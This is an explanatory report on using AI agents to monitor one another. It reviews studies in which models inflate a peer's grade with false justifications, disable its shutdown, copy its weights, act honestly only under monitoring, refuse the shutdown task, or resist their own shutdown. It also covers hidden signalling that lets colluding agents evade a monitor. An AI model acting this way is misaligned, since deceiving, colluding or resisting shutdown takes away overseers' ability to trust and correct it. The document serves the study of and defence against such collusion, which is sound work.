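An agent has little need to bribe a monitor that is lenient anyway. The inspectors in Yamanaka who ignored stolen wood out of sympathy took nothing in return. Language-model monitors can also err in a peer's favour without an agreement. Some inflate a score that would otherwise get the peer shut down, and others overlook a fault because they would have made the same mistake.

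### Grading a peer that faces shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) gave eight models a job that would lead to another agent's shutdown if they did it properly. At a fictional AI company, each model either assessed a peer or managed the server that held the peer's weights (its trained parameters), with no instruction to protect the peer. Five of the models came from American companies (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, and GPT-5.2) and three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2.5).

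In one task, the model summarised a year of financial data and assigned a grade from A to C under the company's guidelines. The data showed steady losses, so the correct grade was C, which would trigger the peer's shutdown. In another, it marked 20 of the peer's answers against a benchmark. The researchers had chosen answers that fell below the pass mark.

A company file or a summary in the model's memory also described how well the model had worked with the peer. This record gave a good peer a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral peer 5.2 and a bad peer 2.1.

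Potter and colleagues tested whether a model would protect a peer by misreporting the peer's performance, interfering with the shutdown process, copying the weights to another server, or behaving honestly only when it believed humans were monitoring it. They also recorded open refusals. All eight models protected peers to some extent, even peers they recognised as uncooperative, and protection increased with the trust score.

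Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. These rates are the most striking, but they don't measure how often a monitor would inflate a score. The published misreporting rate is the excess over a baseline, so it should exclude most ordinary grading mistakes.

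Some models did inflate a peer's score to protect it, and GLM 4.7 did so most consistently, according to Gizmodo. Gemini 3 Pro wrote elaborate technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct, and its reasoning included the point that this would lift the peer above the shutdown threshold. Anyone who read only the final report would have seen a passing score and a justification for it.

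Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly. It called the shutdown "unethical", argued that the peer deserved an appeal, and sometimes tried to persuade the user not to go ahead. A company can deal with a refusal much more easily than with an inflated score, because it knows it has no verdict and can ask another monitor. But a monitor that refuses can still delay a sanction, and if every available monitor ran on the same model, they might all refuse.

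Not every model takes a peer's side. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, separately tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3, and found three patterns: overriding the shutdown decision, refusing to carry it out, and complying fully. A peer's presence also made some models protect themselves more. GPT-4o resisted its own shutdown in 1% of cases without a peer and 43% with one.

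### Loyalty, role-play or something else

These scenarios are artificial. Few companies give an agent a file with a numerical trust score for a colleague just before asking it to decide what happens to that colleague, and a model might treat the file as a cue to play a loyal friend. anintent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* relays a related criticism from Axios that the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation. The direction of any resulting bias is hard to know, because a model may behave better than usual if it suspects a safety test, or more dramatically if it thinks it is in a story.

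Similar results have depended on the prompt before. Kahn describes a Google DeepMind study from March 2026 that examined earlier experiments in which models schemed to prevent their own shutdown. Much of that behaviour came from prompts that stressed the importance of the assigned goal, and it almost disappeared without them. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. The team also ran the weight-copying scenarios, which remained invented, in software that companies use to deploy agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the peer's weights.

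Yujin Potter responded to suggestions that the models care about one another by writing, "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation." The researchers' paper lists a genuine motive among the possible causes, along with role-play, patterns absorbed from training data and an overgeneralised idea of harm. Song told Kahn that the team does not know which explanation is right. Duke University (2026) gives an example of such an idea of harm, in which a model that has learned not to hurt people might count deleting a working AI partner as hurting someone.

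An inflated score is equally wrong for the company whatever caused it, but the cause matters for predicting when it will happen again. If the monitor was acting out a role suggested by the trust score, monitors without a file containing such a score might grade fairly. If it was generally reluctant to cause harm, the same reluctance would affect any monitor that knows what a bad grade leads to.

In September 2026, an independent team repeated the scenarios with five of the eight models, running each combination of model, scenario and peer history 50 times and testing only the effects that had been statistically significant. In most scenarios, models again protected good peers more than bad ones. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash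 in their own unchanged set-up, they didn't get their published figures either, possibly because Google had altered the model. The replication therefore supports the direction of the effect more strongly than its size.

The team then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept everything else the same. The four models tested protected the human about as strongly as they had protected the AI peer. This suggests a general reluctance to cause harm rather than a loyalty specific to AIs, although a model playing the role of a loyal colleague might also treat both alike.

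Three further tests give little basis for predicting which models will be lenient:

- In the Qwen3.5 family, protection tended to decline as models grew from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, though not at every step.
- More reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash, reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, and had no consistent effect in Kimi K3.
- Across three stages of training of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, the combined rate of the four protective behaviours barely changed (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1), but its make-up did. Copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while behaving honestly only under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0.

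A developer that tested OLMo only for copying weights would have concluded that training had mostly solved the problem.

### Softer verdicts for strangers

Monitors can be lenient even towards agents they have no history with. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to judge whether 1,520 fixed responses were safe or unsafe. They changed only a short note in the judge's instructions about the consequences of the scores. The table gives the average change in the share of responses judged unsafe, calculated from the paper's detailed results on two safety datasets.

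| Consequence described to the judge | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Low scores lead to retraining | −2.2 |
| Low scores lead to permanent removal | −1.3 |
| High scores lead to use by millions of people | −1.2 |

These shifts are small, though the paper's summary gives somewhat higher figures of 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge and the consequence. Some of the change was an improvement, because the judges had wrongly flagged some safe responses. But the largest drops tended to be on subtly harmful responses, where a judge has the most discretion. The largest on the two safety datasets was for a version of DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 33.1% of such responses with no note and 23.3% when the note said high scores would lead to wide deployment.

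Mercy towards the judged model doesn't explain this pattern well. If mercy were the cause, permanent removal should have produced more leniency than retraining, and the prospect of millions of users should have made a careful judge stricter. Gupta and colleagues suggest that any mention of high stakes may trigger a trained tendency to avoid conflict. The results give no sign that milder penalties would make monitors more candid, so they don't support expecting this side benefit from Ostrom's graduated sanctions.

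The judges' reasoning showed no sign of leniency either. A keyword search of 4,560 judgments by DeepSeek-R1 found no mention of the consequences, though such a search can miss paraphrases. In the replication of the peer-preservation study, by contrast, when Kimi K2.5 copied a peer's weights, its written reasoning almost always acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and justified the choice. Reading a monitor's reasoning can therefore expose some leniency, but the absence of such signs is weak evidence that a verdict was impartial.

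Judges can also accept an agent's claims too readily. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. The most common error in every model family was to accept an incomplete task as a success. The judges relied much more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss failed runs that ended with a claim of success. In the five-agent group, an agent that exceeded its 20 hours but reported staying within them might get past such a monitor without asking it for leniency.

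### Judging one's own work

When two agents run on the same model, each one checks work that it might have produced itself. Many experiments have found that models overrate their own output, a tendency researchers call self-preference. It is hard to separate from general leniency and from honest mistakes.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks where a program could check the answer, such as whether code passes a test. They took the cases where the output had failed and calculated

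(share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes).

A judge that passes 60% of everyone's failures has a ratio of 1. It is very lenient but doesn't favour itself. A judge that passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5.

On the coding benchmark, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5's high ratio need not mean that it passed much bad code, because 97% of its verdicts were correct. On a second benchmark, which tested whether a model had followed simple instructions, most ratios were close to 1. The bias also extended to other models in the judge's family. On medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, but both Llama judges were harder on themselves than on others.

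In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that most measured self-preference arises because judges struggle with hard questions. A judge usually sees its own wrong answers on questions it finds hard, so it may pick the wrong answer whoever wrote it. They tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65% of being the better choice, compared with 42% for other models' wrong answers. Only the 23-point difference can count as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this correction. On news summaries, GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior work over its own.

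The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Pombal and colleagues' ratio already compares the judge's own failures with those of others, but on different questions. When they grouped cases by difficulty, GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group, as Roytburg and colleagues would predict. GPT-5's ratio was zero in the easiest group but stayed between 7 and 15 in the other three. Self-preference therefore seems real in some models and an artefact in many others.

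Both explanations imply a problem when one copy of a model checks another. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that judges favour their own wrong answers mainly on tasks they can't do. A copy of the worker can't do those tasks either, so its checks are weakest on the tasks where the worker most needs them.

Familiar wording may also make a model more lenient towards its copies. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka and Takahashi, 2024) found that models overrate text they find predictable, whether or not they wrote it, and a copy's text would be as predictable to the judge as its own. Pombal and colleagues found that this bias was less strongly linked to predictability than to a judge's ability to recognise its own output.

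How work is presented to a monitor also affects how leniently the monitor judges it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate actions shown either in a new conversation or as the model's own earlier turn. Models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it was in their own turn. In one coding task, a model scored a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when it rated each patch in the same response that produced it. In another setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction.

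Simply telling a model that it had written the work had little effect. This is mildly reassuring for mutual monitoring, because a copy that reads its peer's log in a fresh conversation should mostly avoid this bias, unlike an agent that checks its own work as it goes along. The bias was strongest when models judged what they had just produced, so a developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples may overestimate how well it will do in use. Khullar and colleagues think this bias is unlikely to have the same causes as deliberate collusion, but note that the consequences are similar.

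### Shared blind spots

Suppose the five agents have a rule that counts overnight jobs towards the daily limit of 20 hours, and the model they all run on tends to misread it. One agent uses 20 hours by day and 10 overnight, and believes it has complied. Its monitor reads the log and finds nothing wrong because it misreads the rule in the same way, not because it is doing the other agent a favour.

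Copies share the weights that produced the misreading, so a check by another copy doesn't correct it. They differ only in their context and in the randomness of text generation. A copy may well catch a random slip or a violation it recognizes as one, as copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro did when they denounced false proofs in DeepMind's swarm. It is much less likely to catch a mistake that follows from a belief it shares.

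Researchers measure shared mistakes with an error correlation, which is 0 when one model's errors carry no information about another's and 1 when both err on exactly the same items. If two models each err with probability m and their errors have correlation ρ (rho), both err on the same item with probability

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The models were right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two models each err on 8% of items, this correlation implies that both err on about 4.8% of items, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. When one is wrong, the other is therefore wrong about 60% of the time instead of 8%. Checking a peer's work differs from answering the same question, so the exact figure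 may not carry over to monitoring.

The same correlation limits what a larger group of monitors can add. The variance of the average error among n judges is the same as for

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. This is how several groups score on that measure:

| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
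| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families | 9 | 68% | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The last row comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which used a different task. Nine models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. At a correlation of 0.39, a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.6 independent judges.

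Some of these shared errors may be matters of opinion, because the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. The difficulty of the questions explains little of the shared error, though. Kohli attributes only 7% of the panel's shortfall to difficulty, as measured by human disagreement. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for each item's difficulty for the small open models, the correlation among the leading models barely changed.

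It is less clear whether a common developer makes things worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, however, the correlation was 0.42 between developers and 0.40 within the Gemini family. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared how 38 models wrote by measuring how well a compression program could shorten two models' texts together. The pairs that wrote most alike also shared more wrong answers on unrelated benchmarks, scoring 0.167 on a scale where 0 is chance, compared with 0.086 for the least alike pairs. Using a different model as the monitor is therefore likely to help, but choosing one from a different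 developer guarantees little.

### Why the verdicts can't settle the cause

Suppose the five agents committed 20 violations in a week and their monitor reported eight. The share it reported is the chance that it notices a violation times the chance that it reports one it has noticed. Three different monitors could produce those eight reports. One with a blind spot might notice 40% of the violations and report all of those. A lenient one might notice every violation but report only 40%, and so might one that had agreed with its peers not to report the other twelve. In practice, the company wouldn't know that there had been 20 violations, so the eight reports could also come from a monitor that noticed and reported everything in a week with only eight violations.

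Knowing which agents a monitor spared gives only limited evidence of an agreement. A monitor may overlook only its regular partner's violations without having agreed to do so. The models tested by Potter and colleagues protected peers with a good history more strongly, even though those peers had offered nothing in return. Shared errors would produce the same pattern if the partner is also the only other agent running on the monitor's model.

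The researchers could tell these causes apart because they knew the right answer or obtained a second verdict on the same work with one thing changed, such as its author or the consequences of a low score. Someone with only a list of verdicts has neither, and so cannot tell the causes apart.

The right remedy depends on why a monitor fails to report violations. A penalty for silence could deter a side deal and perhaps some leniency, but it can't make a monitor notice a violation it would otherwise miss. More frequent checks can make up for random omissions. In the running example, checking a fifth of the time is just enough to deter a violation. If the monitor reports only 40% of the violations it checks, the expected sanction falls from 4 points to 1.6, and the company would have to check half the time to restore it. But if the monitor always misses one kind of violation, an agent that discovers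 which kind can repeat it without penalty, however often the monitor checks.

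## Hidden signals and the detection of collusion

If two agents openly agree in messages to overlook each other's violations, a company that reads those messages will catch them. The company could miss the agreement if the agents hid it in text that looks like ordinary work. Hiding a message this way is called steganography, or hidden signalling. Encryption makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide that the message exists, so an encrypted message would probably arouse suspicion.

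The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the basic situation in 1983 as the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters only if he can read them, and he will stop any that look suspicious. The prisoners therefore have to hide the plan in letters that seem innocent to him. In mutual monitoring, the monitor and the agent it checks are in the prisoners' position, and the company is the warden.

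The prisoners need a motive, a convention that they both know and the warden doesn't, and some freedom in how they write, because a letter that could be written in only one way can't carry a hidden message. In the running example, the motive is the 15 points that a pair gains when the monitor stays silent, and ordinary language gives agents plenty of freedom. The convention is probably the hardest part for agents that have never had a private conversation, although two copies of one model might settle on the same convention because they tend to make the same choices.

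### One bit is enough

A monitor that is willing to collude needs only one bit of information to know whether to let a particular violation pass. An escape plan requires more, because it must specify a time, a place and a route.

This makes it hard to stop the signal by narrowing the channel. A report that an agent could word in 200 equally acceptable ways can carry up to log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Limiting the agent to four wordings removes almost three-quarters of that capacity, but it leaves two bits, and the pair needs only one. Sixteen such reports could together carry 32 bits, so a longer message would also get through eventually.

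Two agents that have already agreed to let everything pass don't need a signal, and tacit collusion doesn't require any messages. A hidden signal is most useful when a monitor checks many agents and must recognise its partner, or when the partner wants protection only on certain days.

### What models can do

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) were the first to treat the problem formally for language models, in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*. They found that the leading models of the time were getting better at hidden signalling, and that monitoring and rewording were limited as countermeasures.

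*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Mathew and others in which badly specified training rewards caused simple hidden signals to emerge without anyone asking for them. It also cites a 2026 finding by Rippin and others that models with coding tools and some means of coordinating can produce signals that meet a formal standard of security.

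These experiments show that models can signal secretly under favourable conditions, but not that agents do so in ordinary use. In the mutual-approval experiments, many pairs discussed their agreement openly because nothing discouraged them. A company that starts punishing open agreements would give agents a reason to hide them.

### What "undetectable" means

An observer who doesn't know the convention can't decode the signal, but may still notice that the messages are unusual. Innocent messages follow one probability distribution and signal-carrying messages follow another, so detection is a statistical test of which distribution produced the observed messages.

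Suppose 30% of innocent reports are unusually long, compared with 40% of reports that carry a signal. If the company flags every long report, it catches 40% of the signals and wrongly flags 30% of the innocent reports. That is 10 percentage points better than flagging reports at random. Let δ (delta) now stand for the largest advantage that any test of the messages could achieve. A company that accepts false alarms at a rate α (alpha) can then catch at most

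α + δ

of the signals. If δ is 0.1 and the company tolerates false alarms on 1% of innocent reports, it catches at most 11% of the signals. If the two distributions are identical, δ is zero and no test does better than chance.

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this theory to agents. The observer's advantage δ is at most √(D/2), where D is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Colluders can keep that advantage within 5 percentage points by keeping D at or below 0.005, a very small departure. Sending more information usually raises D, so a pair that needs only one bit can stay much better hidden than one that sends long messages.

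Observers can compensate by pooling evidence. If messages are independent, their values of D add, so 100 messages with a D of 0.005 each have a total D of 0.5. The limit on the observer's advantage then rises from 5 percentage points to 50. A company that tests each day's messages separately and then discards them loses this benefit. But this is only an upper limit, and a real detector may do much worse, especially if the company has a poor idea of what innocent messages look like.

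### Looking for signals in messages and timing

The search for hidden signals is called steganalysis. Ghanem designed a detector for agents that belong to different organisations, such as suppliers bidding on a shared procurement platform. The platform has access to the agents' messages, tool calls and timing, but not to their private instructions or the inside of their models.

The detector combines five types of evidence. It measures whether an agent's messages help predict outcomes such as who wins a contract, whether the outcome depends on which agents are involved, and whether the wording of the messages is unusual. It also looks for patterns in message timing and tool use. A colluding pair that hides its signal from one test may still show up in another.

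The second of these tests is easy to apply to monitors. Suppose agent B has cleared agent A in all 10 checks but other agents in only 20 of 30. The company can shuffle the names on the 40 verdicts many times and count how often A gets 10 clearances by chance. This happens in about 3.5% of shuffles, so the record is unusual but wouldn't trigger an alarm set at 1%. Even a much stronger result would not establish collusion, because A may have broken fewer rules or B may just be lenient.

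Ghanem sets the alarm threshold by running the detector on groups known to be honest and picking the score that only 1% of them exceed. The planned test lets the colluders repeatedly change their convention to evade the detector, which is more demanding than a test against one fixed convention. Ghanem has not yet measured the detector's accuracy or its false-alarm rate in practice, and the results in the August 2026 paper are illustrative placeholders.

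### Looking at what agents do

Colluders can hide their messages more easily than the effects of their actions. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audits a group by measuring its regret, the gap between what it achieved and the best it could have achieved by cooperating.

Suppose five agents each choose one job, and the best assignment earns the group 40 points. Agents A and B have a private channel. A falsely tells everyone that one job is taken, to keep it open for B, but B then picks another. Agent C believes A and takes a job that earns 2 points instead of the open one, which would have earned 8. The group earns 34 points, so its regret is 6.

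The audit also calculates each agent's own regret, meaning how much more it could have earned by changing its choice while the others kept theirs. C's regret is 6. If everyone else's is 0, A and B have an average regret of 0, and the other three agents have an average of 2. The difference, 2, is the coalition advantage. A positive value means the suspected colluders made better choices for themselves than the rest of the group.

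Nakamura and colleagues used this method on 19 models in simulations of hospital logistics, software work and meeting scheduling. They gave two agents a secret channel and compared the results with those from runs where all agents used one public channel. Separately, an AI judge read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Instructions to the pair | Models whose coalition advantage rose | Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 |
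| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate with the whole group | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The count in the first row is, on its own, weak evidence that agents with a secret channel often favour each other without discussing it. Any rise above zero counted, and if every model had an even chance of a rise or a fall, 11 or more of the 19 would show a rise about a third of the time. The 15 rises out of 19 for pairs that were told to favour themselves are much harder to explain by chance.

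The agents' messages often did not match their actions. Some agents planned to collude but then chose cooperative actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage while their conversation looked innocent. An auditor who reads only the messages would wrongly accuse the first group and miss the second.

In the hospital simulation, a coalition that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved its aims more reliably than one made up only of departments. A monitor whose reports trigger penalties has similar power over its peers, so it deserves closer scrutiny than an ordinary member. Auditing the secret channel reduced collusion significantly, as did checking agents' claims before others acted on them.

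The main limitation of regret is that calculating it requires knowing what each possible choice would have earned. Nakamura and colleagues chose one-step tasks where a program can calculate this, and they also assumed that the auditor knows which agents to suspect. COLOSSEUM compares groups with a control rather than flagging collusion, so it has no false-alarm rate in the usual sense. Adding a private channel also gives two agents more chance to coordinate honestly, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of that extra chance from the effect of secrecy.

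Regret can also miss a plain theft. If one of the five agents in the running example takes 30 hours and its monitor doesn't report it, the thief's work is worth 12 points and the other four agents' work is worth 7 each. The total is still 40, so the group's regret is zero. The coalition advantage is also zero if the victims could not have obtained more hours within the rules. A company would catch this theft with a usage meter.

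### Looking inside the model

An agent that says nothing suspicious may be processing a collusive plan internally. As a language model writes, each stage of its calculations produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers.

Rose and colleagues built a set of tests called NARCBench for detecting collusion this way. In its main task, four agents discuss a decision and vote. In the colluding groups, two agents have private instructions to steer the vote towards a worse option. A probe gives each agent a suspicion score, and the detector combines the four scores into one for the group.

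If four agents score 2.4, 2.0, 0.3 and 0.1, one method takes the highest score, 2.4. Another subtracts the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two, which gives 2.2 − 0.2 = 2.0. The first works well when a single agent stands out, and the second suits a pair. No method was best across all the tasks and models, which Rose and colleagues argue is to be expected because the best test depends on how many agents collude and how strongly the collusion shows.

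The researchers report accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the committee task, probes for all four open models reached 1.00. They then tried the same probes on new tasks, including a blackjack game where one player secretly passed information to a partner through ordinary table talk. The best method for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on these tasks. Claude Sonnet, reading only the transcripts, caught 11 of 20 colluding games, even when given examples from the committee task.

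These scores overstate how well the detector would work in practice. On a mix of other tasks, such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation, the best method caught only 38% of colluding groups at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the mix included only 36 honest runs. A detector that raises no false alarms in 36 honest runs could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 8%.

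### Instruction or decision?

A more basic problem with the committee results is that all the colluders had received an instruction to collude and none of the honest agents had. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, without detecting whether the agent had decided to follow it.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested collusion probes on agents that received the same instruction as the colluders but refused it. A probe trained with the NARCBench method could not distinguish the two groups (AUROC 0.46). A monitor that turned down a bribe might therefore look as guilty to such a probe as one that took it.

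Several detectors were then compared on 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 innocent discussions. The detectors scored each discussion before the vote, because a detector with access to the votes can find successful collusion just by checking who voted for the wrong option.

| What the detector uses | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public messages, word-based classifier | 20% | 0.68 |
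| Public messages, best AI judge | 25% | 0.67 |
| Activations, NARCBench training method | 6% | 0.78 |
| Activations, trained to exclude refusers | 86% | 0.99 |
| Activations, trained on agents' free choices | 45% | 0.91 |

The text detectors did badly partly because there was little to find. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote.

The probe with the 86% result also relied mostly on the instruction. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction from the text and ran the same messages through the model again, the probe's score for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. To train the probe in the last row, they gave every agent the same instruction and let it choose whether to follow it, so the probe had to learn from the choice. That probe still had an AUROC of 0.73 without the instruction, but it caught fewer than half of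 the attempts to collude.

Detecting the instruction to collude is still useful if a company can't see it, for example because an outsider slipped it into an agent's input. It is less useful for finding two agents that agreed to collude on their own. Rose and colleagues tried their probes on a version of the mutual-approval game in which nobody instructs the agents to collude. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best reached 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on published records of the same game, while a simple word-counting classifier reached 0.89 because agents often discussed the arrangement openly in their messages.

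That last result seems to conflict with Rose and colleagues, who found collusive reasoning in only 2 of 229 episodes where at least one agent colluded. But they looked for it in the agents' justifications and reflections, not in the messages between agents, and they ran the game again with a different model. They also leave open whether their agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly. A company should probably read the conversations before it invests in probes.

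Mohsin and Rahman's second task is closer to monitoring. A review board decides whether to accept a code change that contains a hidden flaw, and the colluders try to get it approved. The probe trained to exclude refusers caught 87% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and its performance again depended heavily on the instruction. When the researchers moved a probe from committees to code review without adjusting its threshold, false alarms rose from 1% to 2.5%. They rose to 4% when a probe was moved from code review to committees. A company would therefore need to reset the threshold for each new kind of work, using examples of honest behaviour.

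Agents may also try to evade a probe. When the researchers told agents that a monitor was reading their internal states, the probe caught 71% of attempts, down from 87%. It caught 55% when they also told the colluders to avoid detection. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Agents trained to evade the probe, rather than only asked to, might succeed more often.

Probes also need access to every agent's activations. A company that runs open models on its own machines has this access, and so does the developer of a closed model. A company that rents a closed model over the internet does not, and neither does a marketplace where agents from many owners interact.

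Even a good detector produces many false accusations when collusion is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 groups collude. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 honest groups. If it catches 86% of the colluding groups, 86 of its 185 alarms are correct. If it catches 45%, 45 of its 144 alarms are correct. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate a group, but a company that penalised every flagged group would punish more honest groups than guilty ones.

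### Rewording and fixed formats

A company can also try to disrupt a signal that it can't detect, for example by having another model reword each message before delivery without changing its meaning. This destroys a signal that depends on the sender's exact words, even if the company doesn't know the convention.

Rewording is less effective against signals that don't depend on word choice. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) found that messages hidden in the broader pattern of a model's written reasoning survived rewording by a strong model more often than messages hidden in particular words. This held across four model families. Rewording that targeted the right kind of pattern blocked much of the hidden communication, but a company might not know what to look for.

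*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) proposes a way to measure how well such defences work. Its "steganographic gap" compares how useful a message is to the intended receiver with how useful it is to the overseer. A defence can reduce the gap by making the message less useful to the receiver or more useful to the overseer. In a simple test task, a model trained to reword messages reduced the gap, and so did giving the overseer more time to reason.

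Rewording every message requires another model call and can damage evidence. If a monitor reports that an agent used 20.4 hours and the rewording model changes this to "about 20", the message no longer shows the violation. The company can keep the original for auditors and exempt figures and log entries from rewording, though hidden signals could survive in the exempted parts.

Reports in a fixed format need little wording. The monitor might fill in a form with the agent's name, the rule, the hours used and a verdict. Ghanem expects hidden signalling to be harder when tools accept only structured inputs and convert them to a standard form. Releasing reports at set times would also prevent most signalling through their timing.

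The number of free choices matters more than the length of the form. Ten yes-or-no fields can carry ten bits if the monitor can fill them in as it likes. If a program can check nine of them against the usage log, false entries in those nine will show up. That leaves one bit, which may be all the pair needs to collude.

Forms also make it harder to report a problem that their designer didn't expect. The whistleblowers in DeepMind's swarm reported a flaw in the grader, and a form listing the usual offences might have had no place for it. A separate free-text channel to a human auditor would solve this, provided the agents being monitored can't read it.

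Neither measure can remove the verdict, because a monitor has to be able to choose between reporting an agent and clearing it. If the two agreed in advance to collude, the monitor only has to clear the agent falsely, and there may be no hidden message to find. A company can still test the verdict directly by planting violations and checking whether the monitor reports them.

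## Designs that keep monitors independent

A monitor is independent if its verdict does not depend on the interests or messages of the agent it checks, or on flaws the two share. No single design achieves this, because a monitor can rely on a peer for rewards or future favours, or share beliefs with it from the same training. Each design below removes one of these sources of dependence.

| Design | What it removes | Evidence so far |
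| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment and central pay | The monitored party's power to choose and reward its monitor | Field experiment with firms |
| Rotation | Long relationships between two agents | One experiment with AI agents |
| Anonymity | Knowledge of who is checking whom | Part of several AI experiments, none of which measured its effect |
| Different models | Shared flaws | Several experiments with AI judges and monitors |
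| Planted violations | The monitor's ability to stay silent unnoticed | Common practice with people, one small test with AI agents |
| Leniency for the first to confess | Trust between colluders | Widely used against cartels |
| Counter-collusion contracts | Trust between colluders who have a binding side agreement | Mathematical proof and a software trial |
| Records that agents can't alter, and human appeal | The agents' control over evidence and final decisions | Recommended in recent guidance, effect not measured separately |

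### Who chooses and pays the monitor

In Gujarat, India, factories that could pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The factory chooses and pays the firm, so an auditor that reports high pollution risks losing a customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement.

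Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' readings to check how accurate the usual audits were. For airborne particles, auditors put 7% of factories above the legal limit, while the engineers put 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, less than the cost of taking all the required readings, so some auditors were probably inventing numbers.

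The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For a randomly chosen half of them, the rules changed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
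- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties from the regulator.

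Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for factories assigned to them than for factories that hired them. So the improvement came from the rules, not from more honest firms joining the scheme.

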